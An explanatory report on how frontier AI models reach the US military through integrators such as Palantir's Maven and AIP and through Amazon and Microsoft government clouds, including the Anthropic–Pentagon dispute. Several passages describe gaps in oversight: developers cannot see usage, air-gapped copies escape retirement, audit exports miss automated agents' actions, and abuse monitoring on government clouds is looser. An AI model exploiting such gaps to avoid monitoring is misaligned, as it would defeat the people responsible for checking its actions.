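# How frontier AI models reach militaries through integrators and cloud platforms

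## What stands between an AI developer and a military user?

Frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The United States military uses them to analyze intelligence, review documents and write software, but it often gets them from a company other than the developer that trained them. A cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out the computers a model runs on. An integrator such as Palantir or Scale AI connects a model to a customer's data, tools and procedures and sells the result as one system. A weapons maker may put a model inside its own product. These companies are all intermediaries, and a single request may pass through two of them before it reaches a model.

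Claude is the best-documented case because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and the lawsuit made many of the arrangements public. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it is undisputed that Anthropic's only role in putting Claude on military systems is to provide the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that contracts directly with the government. Other organizations then run the model, test it and connect it to military data.

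### One request, four layers

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement through which an analyst on a secret network could, for example, ask Claude to summarize forty reports about one port. Claude became available inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), a product for building AI applications on a customer's own data. It ran through SageMaker, Amazon's service for running AI models, in a Palantir environment accredited for secret data and supported by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

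The outermost layer is the analyst's workplace. The government owns the reports, controls the network and decides who may open which files.

The analyst types into an application that belongs to the integrator, in this case Palantir. The application can collect the relevant reports and add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, such as "keep the summary to one page and cite report numbers". It then forwards the request with these additions. According to Palantir's *LLM provider compatible APIs*, the company's general product accepts requests in each developer's own format and adds usage limits, data-governance rules and tracking as it relays them.

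The model can be a fairly small part of what the integrator sells. Language models usually make up about 10 to 20 percent of a customized application, according to people at Palantir who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* in March 2026 that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

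The request next reaches the cloud, where computers hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. In Bedrock, Amazon's commercial service for models from many developers, AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The cloud provider may also record the traffic. AWS's *Data retention* says that for the Claude Fable 5 models in the commercial service, AWS stores requests and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Anthropic makes the review a condition of access.

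The model is at the center, and the developer trained and owns it. Training shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. Anthropic built separate versions for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which refuse less than the public ones. The model's answer passes back through the cloud and the application to the analyst.

A model often has two other safeguards, a safety classifier and a usage policy. A safety classifier is a separate program that scores or blocks requests and answers judged harmful. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene in real time. The District Court found that Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, and Anthropic cannot see those scores. A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may do with its model. It binds customers only through contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its policy on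 the Pentagon and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

One company can own more than one of the four layers. Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, a list that the company keeps current, shows two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reaching government users through either Microsoft's cloud or Amazon's. Palantir also hosts some models itself, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run without the developer's involvement. In that case Palantir owns both the integrator's application and the hosting, and OpenAI has no part in running the model.

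### Impact Levels and air-gapped networks

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Pentagon's information technology agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists the four current levels.

| Level | Data it covers | How the cloud connects |
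|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information without special controls | Through the cloud provider's ordinary internet connection |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive, but not secret | Through the military's own access points |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs extra protection, and unclassified national security systems | Through the military's own access points |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | Standalone, or connected to Secret networks |

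The guide does not cover anything classified above Secret. Officials still refer to "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, and the isolation that DISA requires at IL6 serves that purpose. This isolation affects the developer more than any other feature of the arrangement. With an ordinary commercial customer, a developer can replace a model overnight, watch for misuse and close an account. It can do none of this remotely on an air-gapped network, and someone with authority over the network has to bring in each new version. In Claude's case, the cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new model before operational use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the testing, as the District Court noted.

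Software needs two approvals to run on these clouds. DISA first grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, which confirms that the service meets the requirements for a given level. The military office that builds a system on that cloud must then obtain an authority to operate for that system. The second approval relies partly on the first, and AWS says its authorization can be reused to shorten the assessment of whatever a military customer builds on its cloud. By 2025 AWS held authorizations for its GovCloud at IL4 and IL5 and for its Secret Region at IL6, according to Cyber Exchange's *Current Cloud Service Providers* (2025).

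Because of these approvals, military users' access depends on both the model and the cloud it runs on, and they may not get the newest models. In late 2026, Palantir offered OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models only to commercial customers, while several of Google's Gemini 4 models were already available to Pentagon users at IL4 and IL5 through Google's cloud. Google's smaller Gemma 4 models, which ran on Amazon's cloud, were available at IL4 to defense contractors but not to the Pentagon.

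### Why developers went through intermediaries

Security accreditation was the most immediate obstacle. According to Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company began building partnerships and seeking approvals for government work in 2023. It lacked IL6 accreditation, but Palantir and AWS were among the limited number of companies that had it, and their accreditation put Claude on a secret-level system in November 2024. Anthropic received its own authorization for unclassified work at IL4 and IL5 seven months later, in June 2025, through FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud products.

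People, as well as software, need approval. To support classified projects, a company needs a facility clearance and its staff need personal clearances. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the District Court. DISA also restricts who may administer a system, even below the classified levels. From IL4 upward, administrators must be US citizens, US nationals or "U.S. persons", a legal category that includes permanent residents. A young company with researchers from all over the world cannot quickly meet these rules with its existing staff.

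Contracts were a third reason. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* observed at the time that companies experienced with federal procurement rules had a head start. An integrator that already holds a contract can add a model to a product the military is using, so the developer can supply the integrator without winning a contract of its own. Anthropic signed its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in July 2025, about eight months after Claude arrived through Palantir.

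A model also needs access to an agency's reports, maps and databases to be of much use to an analyst, but the agency cannot simply send them to the developer. DISA requires military offices to make sure that cloud developers do not move controlled data from Pentagon networks to their own corporate ones. The model therefore has to run where the data is kept, and integrators had already built the software that stores, sorts and displays much of that data.

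By the end of 2025 Anthropic had its own authorization and clearances and a direct agreement, yet the Pentagon was still using Claude Gov through partners' platforms. This suggests that accreditation explains how intermediaries became involved, while data and working software better explain why they stayed. The evidence is thin, though, because the direct route had hardly been tried. Work under Anthropic's direct agreement had mostly consisted of scoping possible uses.

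### Four routes to the user

In the integrator route, the military buys a finished system that includes the model as a component. Palantir's AIP is the main example. Claude's military use drew the most attention in Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis, targeting and command. Scale AI took the same route with Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama.

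A cloud provider gives the agency access to a model on an accredited cloud, but not a finished application. The agency or a contractor it hires builds the application, writes the system prompt, and connects the data. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* listed Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds up to IL5, and Claude Gov on Amazon's cloud for classified work. Albergotti also reported that Claude was available through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud, separately from Palantir's platform.

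A weapons maker can build a model into equipment or into the software that controls it. The public record is poorest for this route. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (November 2024) reported that Meta had recently decided to let US defense contractors use Llama. A contractor with Llama's weights can develop a product without Meta's involvement. Contractors use closed models too. The District Court found that defense contractors supply the government with products that integrate Claude, and also with products that they created using Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". The difference matters because a model inside a drone's control software affects what the drone does each time it flies, whereas a model that only helped an engineer write the code is not part of the delivered drone.

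Finally, the developer can contract with the Pentagon directly. Anthropic announced such an agreement in July 2025, for prototypes tuned on Pentagon data, with a ceiling of $200 million over two years. The Pentagon also negotiated directly with Anthropic in autumn 2025 about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform for unclassified work. But a direct contract does not remove the need for a cloud platform, because the model still has to run on accredited computers, which often belong to someone else.

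A model can take several of these routes at once. In mid-2025, Claude was reaching national security agencies through Palantir and on AWS as Anthropic began work under its direct agreement. The Pentagon's later agreements make the categories even harder to separate. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the official announcement of May 2026, uses the name "frontier artificial intelligence companies" for developers such as OpenAI and Google, cloud providers such as Oracle, and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

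Four steps mark how the arrangement developed:

- **November 2024:** Claude became available in Palantir's IL6 environment.
- **June and July 2025:** the Pentagon made direct prototype agreements with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.
- **February 2026:** the Pentagon and Anthropic broke over two limits on Claude's use, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
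- **May 2026:** the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, Anthropic not among them, for its classified networks.

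## How does Palantir build frontier models into Maven?

Palantir connects language models to Maven Smart System through its AIP platform, which first brought Claude onto a secret-level system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that Claude was the first frontier model on the classified networks where Maven runs, and that it powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon replaced the model in 2026.

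Maven's exact configuration is not public, but Palantir publishes detailed documentation for the general version of AIP, and Maven probably works in much the same way. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents about a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users "interactive assistants equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools". Palantir's public page for *AIP Chatbot Studio*, a commercial tool formerly called AIP Agent Studio, has almost identical wording.

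### Turning data into objects and actions

Palantir's *Integrated platforms* describes the company's standard product as having three parts. Apollo installs and updates the software, Foundry manages the customer's data, and AIP connects language models to that data.

The data usually starts in separate databases, sensor feeds and document stores. Foundry combines it into what Palantir calls an ontology, a shared description of the customer's organization. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* explains that each row of a table becomes an object, such as one aircraft, and each column becomes a property of that object, such as its location. Relationships become links, such as the one between the aircraft and its base. According to Palantir's *The Ontology system*, a military ontology can include both information about the readiness of deployed forces and the procedures for reconnaissance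 and target selection.

Palantir compares objects to nouns and actions to verbs. An action changes one or more objects in a single step, following rules that the customer has written. Palantir's *Action types* gives the example of an action that assigns an employee a new role. The action takes the new role in a standard form, links the employee to a new manager, notifies both managers and checks that the user works in an authorized department, such as human resources. Conditions can also depend on an object's current status. In an example from Palantir's *Submission criteria*, an airline allows a change of airplane only if the user belongs to a certain group and the airplane has a certain status.

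Actions can affect systems outside Palantir's software. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* describes a fictional medical equipment maker whose warehouse, production and business systems update automatically once a plan is approved. The same mechanism could send a military order from a screen to another system.

A language model connected to this system can look up only the types of objects that someone has opened to it, and it can change them only through actions that someone has defined. It has no general access to the customer's databases.

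### Connecting the model

The person who builds an AIP assistant chooses a model, writes its standing instructions and decides what information and tools it gets, according to Palantir's *Getting started*. For simple tasks, the platform can find relevant objects or documents and attach them to each message. For more complicated tasks, the builder gives the model tools to request information or changes while it works on an answer.

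Suppose an analyst asks which tanker aircraft near a certain base could fly today. The platform sends the model the question and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request, such as a query for tankers within a given distance that are ready to fly. Foundry runs the query and returns the results, which the model uses to write its answer. If the analyst then wants to reserve a tanker, the model can fill in the form for a reservation action.

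The builder decides whether that reservation goes through immediately. According to Palantir's *Tools*, actions can run either automatically or after the user confirms them. The builder can also let the model call existing functions, such as a forecast or a route calculation. Ordinary software then does the searching and arithmetic, while the model translates between the analyst's words and the software's queries and forms.

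### Access rights and logs

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over several steps, gets its access rights either from a human user or from the project it belongs to. If an analyst can't open a report, an agent with the analyst's rights can't open it either. The platform recalculates those rights at every interaction and can hide individual rows or columns of a table. A tool works only if the agent also has access to the objects the tool uses.

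The customer decides how much an agent can do on its own. In the medical-equipment example, agents can by default only prepare actions for a human's final review. But the company can let agents it trusts complete actions without review, and it can expand or restrict those permissions at any time. Palantir does not describe any role for the model's developer in this decision, so a developer that wants a human to approve certain actions would have to require that by contract.

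The platform also logs what people and agents do. According to Palantir's *Audit logs*, the records show who did what, when, and which systems it involved. New entries are available within about 15 minutes, and Palantir urges customers to monitor them in their own security systems. According to Palantir's *Monitor audit logs*, the system adds new entries without overwriting old ones. Users can separately view the reasoning a model produced to reach an answer.

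An organization that exports these logs gets only the entries that the platform has attributed to it. Actions by automated accounts, with no human user involved, usually have no such attribution, so an overseer who relied on the export alone could miss some of what agents did on their own.

The developer cannot see any of these records. In *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir promises customers that no staff at the companies hosting outside models can see requests or answers, and that those companies keep neither. Palantir says it obtains technical and contractual guarantees of this before it offers a model. The promise protects customers' data, but it also means that a developer cannot check through AIP whether anyone is breaking its usage policy. The promise covers the general product, but on Maven's classified networks Anthropic had no direct view of Claude's use in any case.

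### Swapping one model for another

Palantir calls AIP "model-agnostic" and offers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and others. A customer's administrator accepts the terms for each family of models, then turns it on or off in a control panel. The administrator can also allow a family for one part of the organization and block it for another, according to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*. Some families stay locked for legal, geographical or technical reasons until Palantir's support staff unlock them.

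Customers can also connect their own models. According to Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP*, these can run on the customer's hardware, even on an air-gapped network. Palantir generally recommends the models it has selected, and suggests that customers connect their own if they have legal constraints or specially trained models.

Switching models can be quick, but adapting the workflows that use them takes longer. Palantir warns that turning off a family of models breaks every workflow that depends on it. Two models may also respond differently to the same instructions, and the faster of AIP's two methods for calling tools works with only some models. AIP therefore lets builders try two models side by side on the same task. Palantir's *AIP architecture* also describes a testing system that can run the same test cases on several models. For a large system, someone has to rerun those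 tests for each workflow and repair whatever has stopped working.

Developers have some power over when customers change models. When a developer announces a retirement date for a model, Palantir first stops customers from building new workflows on it and later removes it, according to Palantir's *Model Catalog*. Customers must switch to another model before the removal. This process applies to Palantir's connected, general product. It is less clear whether a developer's retirement date has any force on an air-gapped network, since whoever holds the weights there can keep running them.

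Palantir's software could accept several models, but in practice Maven had only one. Palantir's public list of models covers government clouds only up to IL5, while Maven runs on classified networks, where few models were available. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work.

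### What Maven takes in and what its users do

Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir became the main company involved. The project began with computer-vision models that could find cars and people in drone footage. But the military made decisions using whiteboards, slides, paper, chat and email, and the detections did not fit into that process. According to Pirate Wires' *How the military is using Palantir*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that the real problem had been "workflow".

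Maven Smart System addresses that problem by bringing drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents together on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such systems, people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

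In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model marks a possible target with a yellow box. A user selects the target and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, with their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. Maven can rank these options. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Stanley said this once took eight or nine separate systems, with people moving information between them by hand. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

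The software as a whole seems to save a lot of labor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 people.

### Which steps a language model performs

Language models do a different kind of work from the computer-vision models. CSIS's account suggests this division of labor:

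| Step | What performs it |
|---|---|
| Finding and labeling objects in images and video | Computer-vision model |
| Checking those labels | Person |
| Finding patterns in thousands of detections over time | Language model |
| Answering questions about reports and other documents | Language model |
| Interpreting an enemy's intentions and developing courses of action | Language model, working with an analyst |
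| Ranking aircraft and weapons for a strike | Recommendation algorithm of an unspecified kind |
| Ordering the strike | Person |
| Looking up rules on sharing intelligence with allies | Language model |

Much of the evidence for the language-model rows comes from Sean Batir, Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, who spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on Project Maven. The rest comes from Palantir's unpublished documentation. It mentions Maven Threads, which lets users work with documents they upload, and Maven Logic, which lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Neither source shows how often analysts use each feature.

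For several years from 2022, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for Maven's licenses and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models.

The two kinds of model can also fail in different ways. A computer-vision model might label a farm truck as a missile launcher. A language model might misstate what a report says, or propose a poor plan based on accurate detections. When a language model summarizes thousands of detections, it can repeat the vision model's labeling mistakes in fluent prose, where they are harder to notice.

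### An example from Palantir's demonstration

In 2023 Palantir published a video of AIP in a fictional military scenario. The video shows how the parts could fit together, but it demonstrates what Palantir planned to offer rather than Maven in use. Vice's *Palantir demos AI to fight wars* describes an operator monitoring eastern Europe who receives an alert that an enemy is massing equipment near friendly forces.

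The operator first types a request for more details to a chatbot. AIP brings up satellite images, and an object-detection model finds an enemy tank in them, according to *A military chatbot can create battle plans*. This step depends mainly on the image model. The operator also asks what kind of unit this might be. A language model is better suited to that question because answering it requires combining the sighting with information about enemy forces in the region.

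Next, the operator tells AIP to send a surveillance drone, and live video on the screen confirms that the tank is there. In Palantir's documentation, sending the drone would be an "action". The language model can turn the typed sentence into a request with a place and a type of aircraft, but other software has to check the request and pass it on.

The operator then asks for three courses of action. The language model contributes most at this step, because it has to turn facts about enemy and friendly forces into written plans that a commander can compare. Later in the video, the operator uses the chatbot to organize the jamming of enemy communications.

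The language models in the demonstration were Dolly-v2-12b, Flan-T5XL and GPT-NeoX-20B, which have 3 billion to 20 billion weights and were small even in 2023. All three are open-weight, so Palantir could build the demonstration without any developer's involvement. When Claude later filled this role in the real system, Palantir gained a far more capable model and a supplier with its own rules.

In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described how detections from drone sensors flowed into Maven. An AIP agent then read them and suggested what they might mean and what to do next.

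### Contracts, users and a permanent place in the budget

In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Each of these commands directs US forces in a region or for a particular mission. A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of Palantir's Project Maven contract to more than $1 billion, and in autumn 2025 it added work on Maven Smart System to that contract. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon can order under the contract, so actual spending may be lower.

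Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Palantir says the number has doubled every six months for more than two years, and the growth from May to January fits that rate almost exactly. These figures cover all Maven users, and the number who use its language-model features is not public.

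On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, so it does not rely on money for experiments. The order also put the Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of all of Maven. That office had signed the Pentagon's direct agreement with Anthropic in 2025, so it was now responsible for both the integrator's product and the developer's contract. The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles.

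NATO allies also use Maven, according to CSIS. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years of access. Poland chose the American software despite Europe's growing push for independence, according to *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026). Each such sale can add a foreign military to the users of a developer's model, and that military has its own laws and its own administrators who choose the settings.

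### Was Claude central to Maven?

Albergotti reported that language models make up 10 to 20 percent of a typical Palantir application, which suggests a small role for Claude. Other accounts make Claude sound much more important. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) described Maven as using Claude to analyze the data it gathers. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision.

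The 10 to 20 percent figure is hard to interpret because the article doesn't explain what the people at Palantir were measuring, which could be code, features, cost or working time. It appeared in the part of the article where Albergotti gives his own view. It also describes Palantir's applications in general, and Maven may not be typical. Palantir has a commercial reason to stress the other 80 to 90 percent, which is the part it builds. No method or data is public for the NGA official's estimate either.

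The 18th Airborne Corps achieved its result with about 20 people in exercises in 2023 and 2024, and Claude became available in Palantir's secret-level environment only in November 2024. The best-documented gain in Maven's productivity therefore came largely or entirely before Claude. Maven did not depend on Claude to combine the data, detect objects or match weapons to targets.

But Claude could be a small part of Maven and still be hard to do without, because it was the only frontier model available to the system. Any feature that needed a frontier model would stop working without it. This explains how Michael could worry about relying on a single supplier even if the 10 to 20 percent estimate was roughly right.

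The replacement of Claude provides some further evidence. In October 2026, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir benefits if customers believe that models are interchangeable, so Sankar is not a neutral source. Still, the Pentagon kept Maven running and growing while it changed models. Most likely, a capable language model had become important to Maven, but Claude in particular could be replaced with enough time and work.

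### Palantir's position on how customers use its software

Palantir does not try to control how the US government uses its technology, which Albergotti describes as a matter of principle for the company. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, explained why in an interview for *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (Mathews, 2026). He said the Pentagon should have "wide license" to use AI products because China, Russia and Iran will build them and use them against American forces. Karp would favor very heavy legal limits if those countries were not going to do this.

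But Karp told Mathews that he was "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and suggested that technology companies agree on them together. He also said that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products domestically. Civil liberties groups doubt Palantir's commitment, and point in particular to its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Palantir answers this criticism partly by citing its privacy and civil liberties team, which helps build protections into its products.

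Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses of Claude for all customers. Palantir builds detailed controls into its software, including access rights, conditions on actions and human review, but lets military customers decide how strict they should be. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Karp told Mathews. Palantir's software was therefore the most practical place to enforce a limit on Claude's use in Maven, but Palantir did not think it was its job to set such limits for the Pentagon.

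## How do Microsoft, Amazon and other clouds deliver models to defense agencies?

When an analyst uses a model through Palantir's software, the model often runs on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers. Both companies also offer models directly to agencies that want to build their own applications. Either way, the cloud provider runs the model and has its own filters, records and terms of use, so it could restrict a military customer even if the integrator chose not to. But Microsoft has monitored its government customers less closely than its commercial ones, and model developers cannot read customers' requests on either company's cloud.

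### How a managed model service works

Cloud providers usually offer another company's model as a managed service, meaning customers pay to use the model without maintaining any machines. The developer supplies the weights, and the provider installs them on its own computers. Customers reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. For each request, the provider checks that the sender has permission, runs the model, returns the answer and adds the cost to the customer's ordinary cloud bill.

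Microsoft's Azure cloud offers OpenAI's models through a service called Azure OpenAI, which is now part of Microsoft Foundry. Microsoft hosts the models in its own environment, with no connection to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API, and OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or the models' responses. Amazon's Bedrock also prevents model developers from seeing customers' requests.

Azure has two kinds of checks. A filter scores every request and answer as it passes through and blocks content that exceeds a set level of harmfulness. Abuse monitoring works more slowly, looking for repeated signs that a customer is breaking Microsoft's rules. It can pick out a sample of suspicious requests for other AI models to review. Microsoft employees may then read them, but a manager must approve each employee's access. OpenAI has no role in this review, even though its model produced the answers.

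Safety filters can interfere with legitimate government work. AWS warns public-sector customers that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a real need, citing a police analyst who reads threatening messages as an example. A military analyst who asks how a militia builds its bombs could face the same problem. Defense agencies therefore have a practical reason to ask for weaker filters, even if they plan nothing a developer would object to.

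### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's classified clouds

Early on, government buyers got OpenAI's models mainly through Microsoft. The federal government was already a large Microsoft customer, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI allowed it to supply OpenAI's products to the government, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI announces availability across cloud providers* (2026).

The approvals came within about six months of each other. By September 3, 2024, DISA had approved Azure OpenAI at IL4 and IL5, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024). On January 16, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that the service was also authorized for its Top Secret cloud, under the intelligence agencies' own security rules. DISA added IL6, the Secret level, in early February. Azure OpenAI then had approval for every US government classification level, which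 Phillips (2025) announced that April in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*.

OpenAI's models therefore had approval for classified work about a year before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Phillips named Palantir as an early adopter of Azure OpenAI on both the Secret and Top Secret clouds. Yet Maven relied on Claude alone. Approval allows an office to use a model, but someone still has to build it into the software people use. The choice of cloud may also have mattered, since Palantir's secret-level environment for Claude ran on Amazon's cloud, while OpenAI's models were on Microsoft's.

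Before 2026, OpenAI had concentrated on unclassified government work, according to *OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit* (Sriram, 2026). This is consistent with Microsoft's earlier approvals, because Microsoft has its own license to OpenAI's models and could sell them on a classified cloud without OpenAI running a classified project. A developer that grants such a license can have its models approved for secret military work while its own staff have little to do with it.

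Other intermediaries build on Azure. In March 2025, Scale AI announced that it would work with Microsoft on planning software for two combatant commands, and the weapons maker Anduril chose Azure as its preferred cloud for AI. A request from one of these companies' products could pass through both that company's software and Microsoft's cloud before reaching a model.

### Whose rules apply on Azure

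An agency that uses OpenAI's models through Azure accepts Microsoft's terms, which include the Product Terms for its Azure subscription and a code of conduct. Microsoft also bills the agency and provides technical support. Because Microsoft is the seller, the limits in OpenAI's usage policy apply to the agency only if Microsoft's terms include them. A customer as large as the Pentagon may be able to negotiate terms that differ from these published ones.

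Any customer can make Azure's filters stricter or looser within limits. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or completely off, or to change the abuse monitoring. Microsoft considers applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. If it agrees to change the monitoring, it stops storing the customer's requests to the model for Microsoft employees to review. Automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can limit the customer's access if the checks suggest severe or repeated abuse.

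Azure Government, the separate cloud for sensitive unclassified work, has had looser monitoring from the start. In mid-2025, Microsoft told its customers there that it had not turned on all abuse monitoring features. Customers had to take reasonable steps to detect and stop uses that broke Microsoft's terms. The filters were on by default, and customers could apply to change them.

Azure OpenAI also stored no customer data in Azure Government at that time. On the commercial service, Microsoft's reviewers work from stored requests, so they probably read none from government customers. If so, the agency using the model was also mainly responsible for noticing misuse. The rules may differ again on the Secret and Top Secret clouds, where only people with clearances could review requests.

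In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, Microsoft (2026) said that AI should not conduct mass surveillance of Americans or put machines in a position to start a war on their own. These views resemble the two limits that Anthropic wanted, whereas Palantir refuses to set limits for the Pentagon. However, the brief does not bind Microsoft's customers.

Microsoft is an integrator as well as a cloud provider. It told the court in the same brief that it builds Anthropic's technology into products it supplies to the Pentagon, and that it would have to change those products and the related contracts if the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. An agency could therefore have relied on Claude through a Microsoft product without choosing Claude from a list of models.

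### Which versions government customers get

Microsoft also decides which versions of OpenAI's models are available in Azure Government and when to retire them, so government customers can get a model later than commercial customers and lose it sooner. In April 2026, the newest model available there was GPT-5.1, in a version dated November 2025. Microsoft's retirement plan for one version of GPT-4o ended all access in Azure Government on March 31, 2026, but let some commercial customers keep it until October.

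The gap later narrowed. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced on September 9 that three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, had reached Azure Government. On the same day, Microsoft added a service for building agents, which lets agencies have a model use approved tools and work through a task in several steps on infrastructure that Microsoft manages. The service overlaps with what Palantir sells, although the agency or its contractor still has to connect the data and design the agent.

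### How OpenAI became free to use other clouds

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft kept its API on Azure, so an agency with data on Amazon's cloud could not simply use OpenAI's closed models there. The companies changed this for national security customers first, and later for everyone else.

Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement of October 28, 2025 generally kept OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure, but it let OpenAI provide API access to US national security customers on any cloud (Microsoft, 2025). Integrators and agencies need this access to build a model into their own software.

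OpenAI used this freedom in March 2026, a few weeks after reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon. It signed a deal to sell its models through Amazon's cloud to defense and other government agencies, for both classified and unclassified work. Sriram reported that the deal would help OpenAI carry out the Pentagon agreement. Amazon already had accredited clouds and military customers, so OpenAI did not need to build its own classified cloud.

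Commercial customers still had fewer choices for a while. In an earlier joint statement about the Amazon partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of previous requests. The companies ended that restriction on April 27, 2026, when they amended their agreement again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud, and Microsoft's license, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive.

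OpenAI also announced its own FedRAMP Moderate authorization that day. Azure OpenAI had held the stricter High authorization since August 2024. For more sensitive work, OpenAI still had to rely on other companies' approved clouds.

Microsoft keeps some advantages under the new agreement. OpenAI's products are supposed to launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. According to the joint statement, the revenue share has always included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft may therefore earn money when an agency uses OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud.

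Microsoft's government customers have not always received new models before Amazon's, despite the promise that products will arrive on Azure first. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the two models reached Amazon's GovCloud on August 24, 2026. They reached Azure Government about two weeks later, in a launch that also included Sol, a third model that was not part of Amazon's launch. The promise may apply only to Azure's commercial regions, where new models usually appear first.

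### How Amazon hosts Claude and OpenAI's models

Amazon has separate regions for different levels of secrecy. GovCloud is for sensitive unclassified data, and US citizens operate it on US soil. The Secret and Top Secret clouds are for classified data. AWS says it recently opened the Secret cloud to cleared companies as well as agencies. A contractor can therefore build a classified product on the same cloud its military customer uses.

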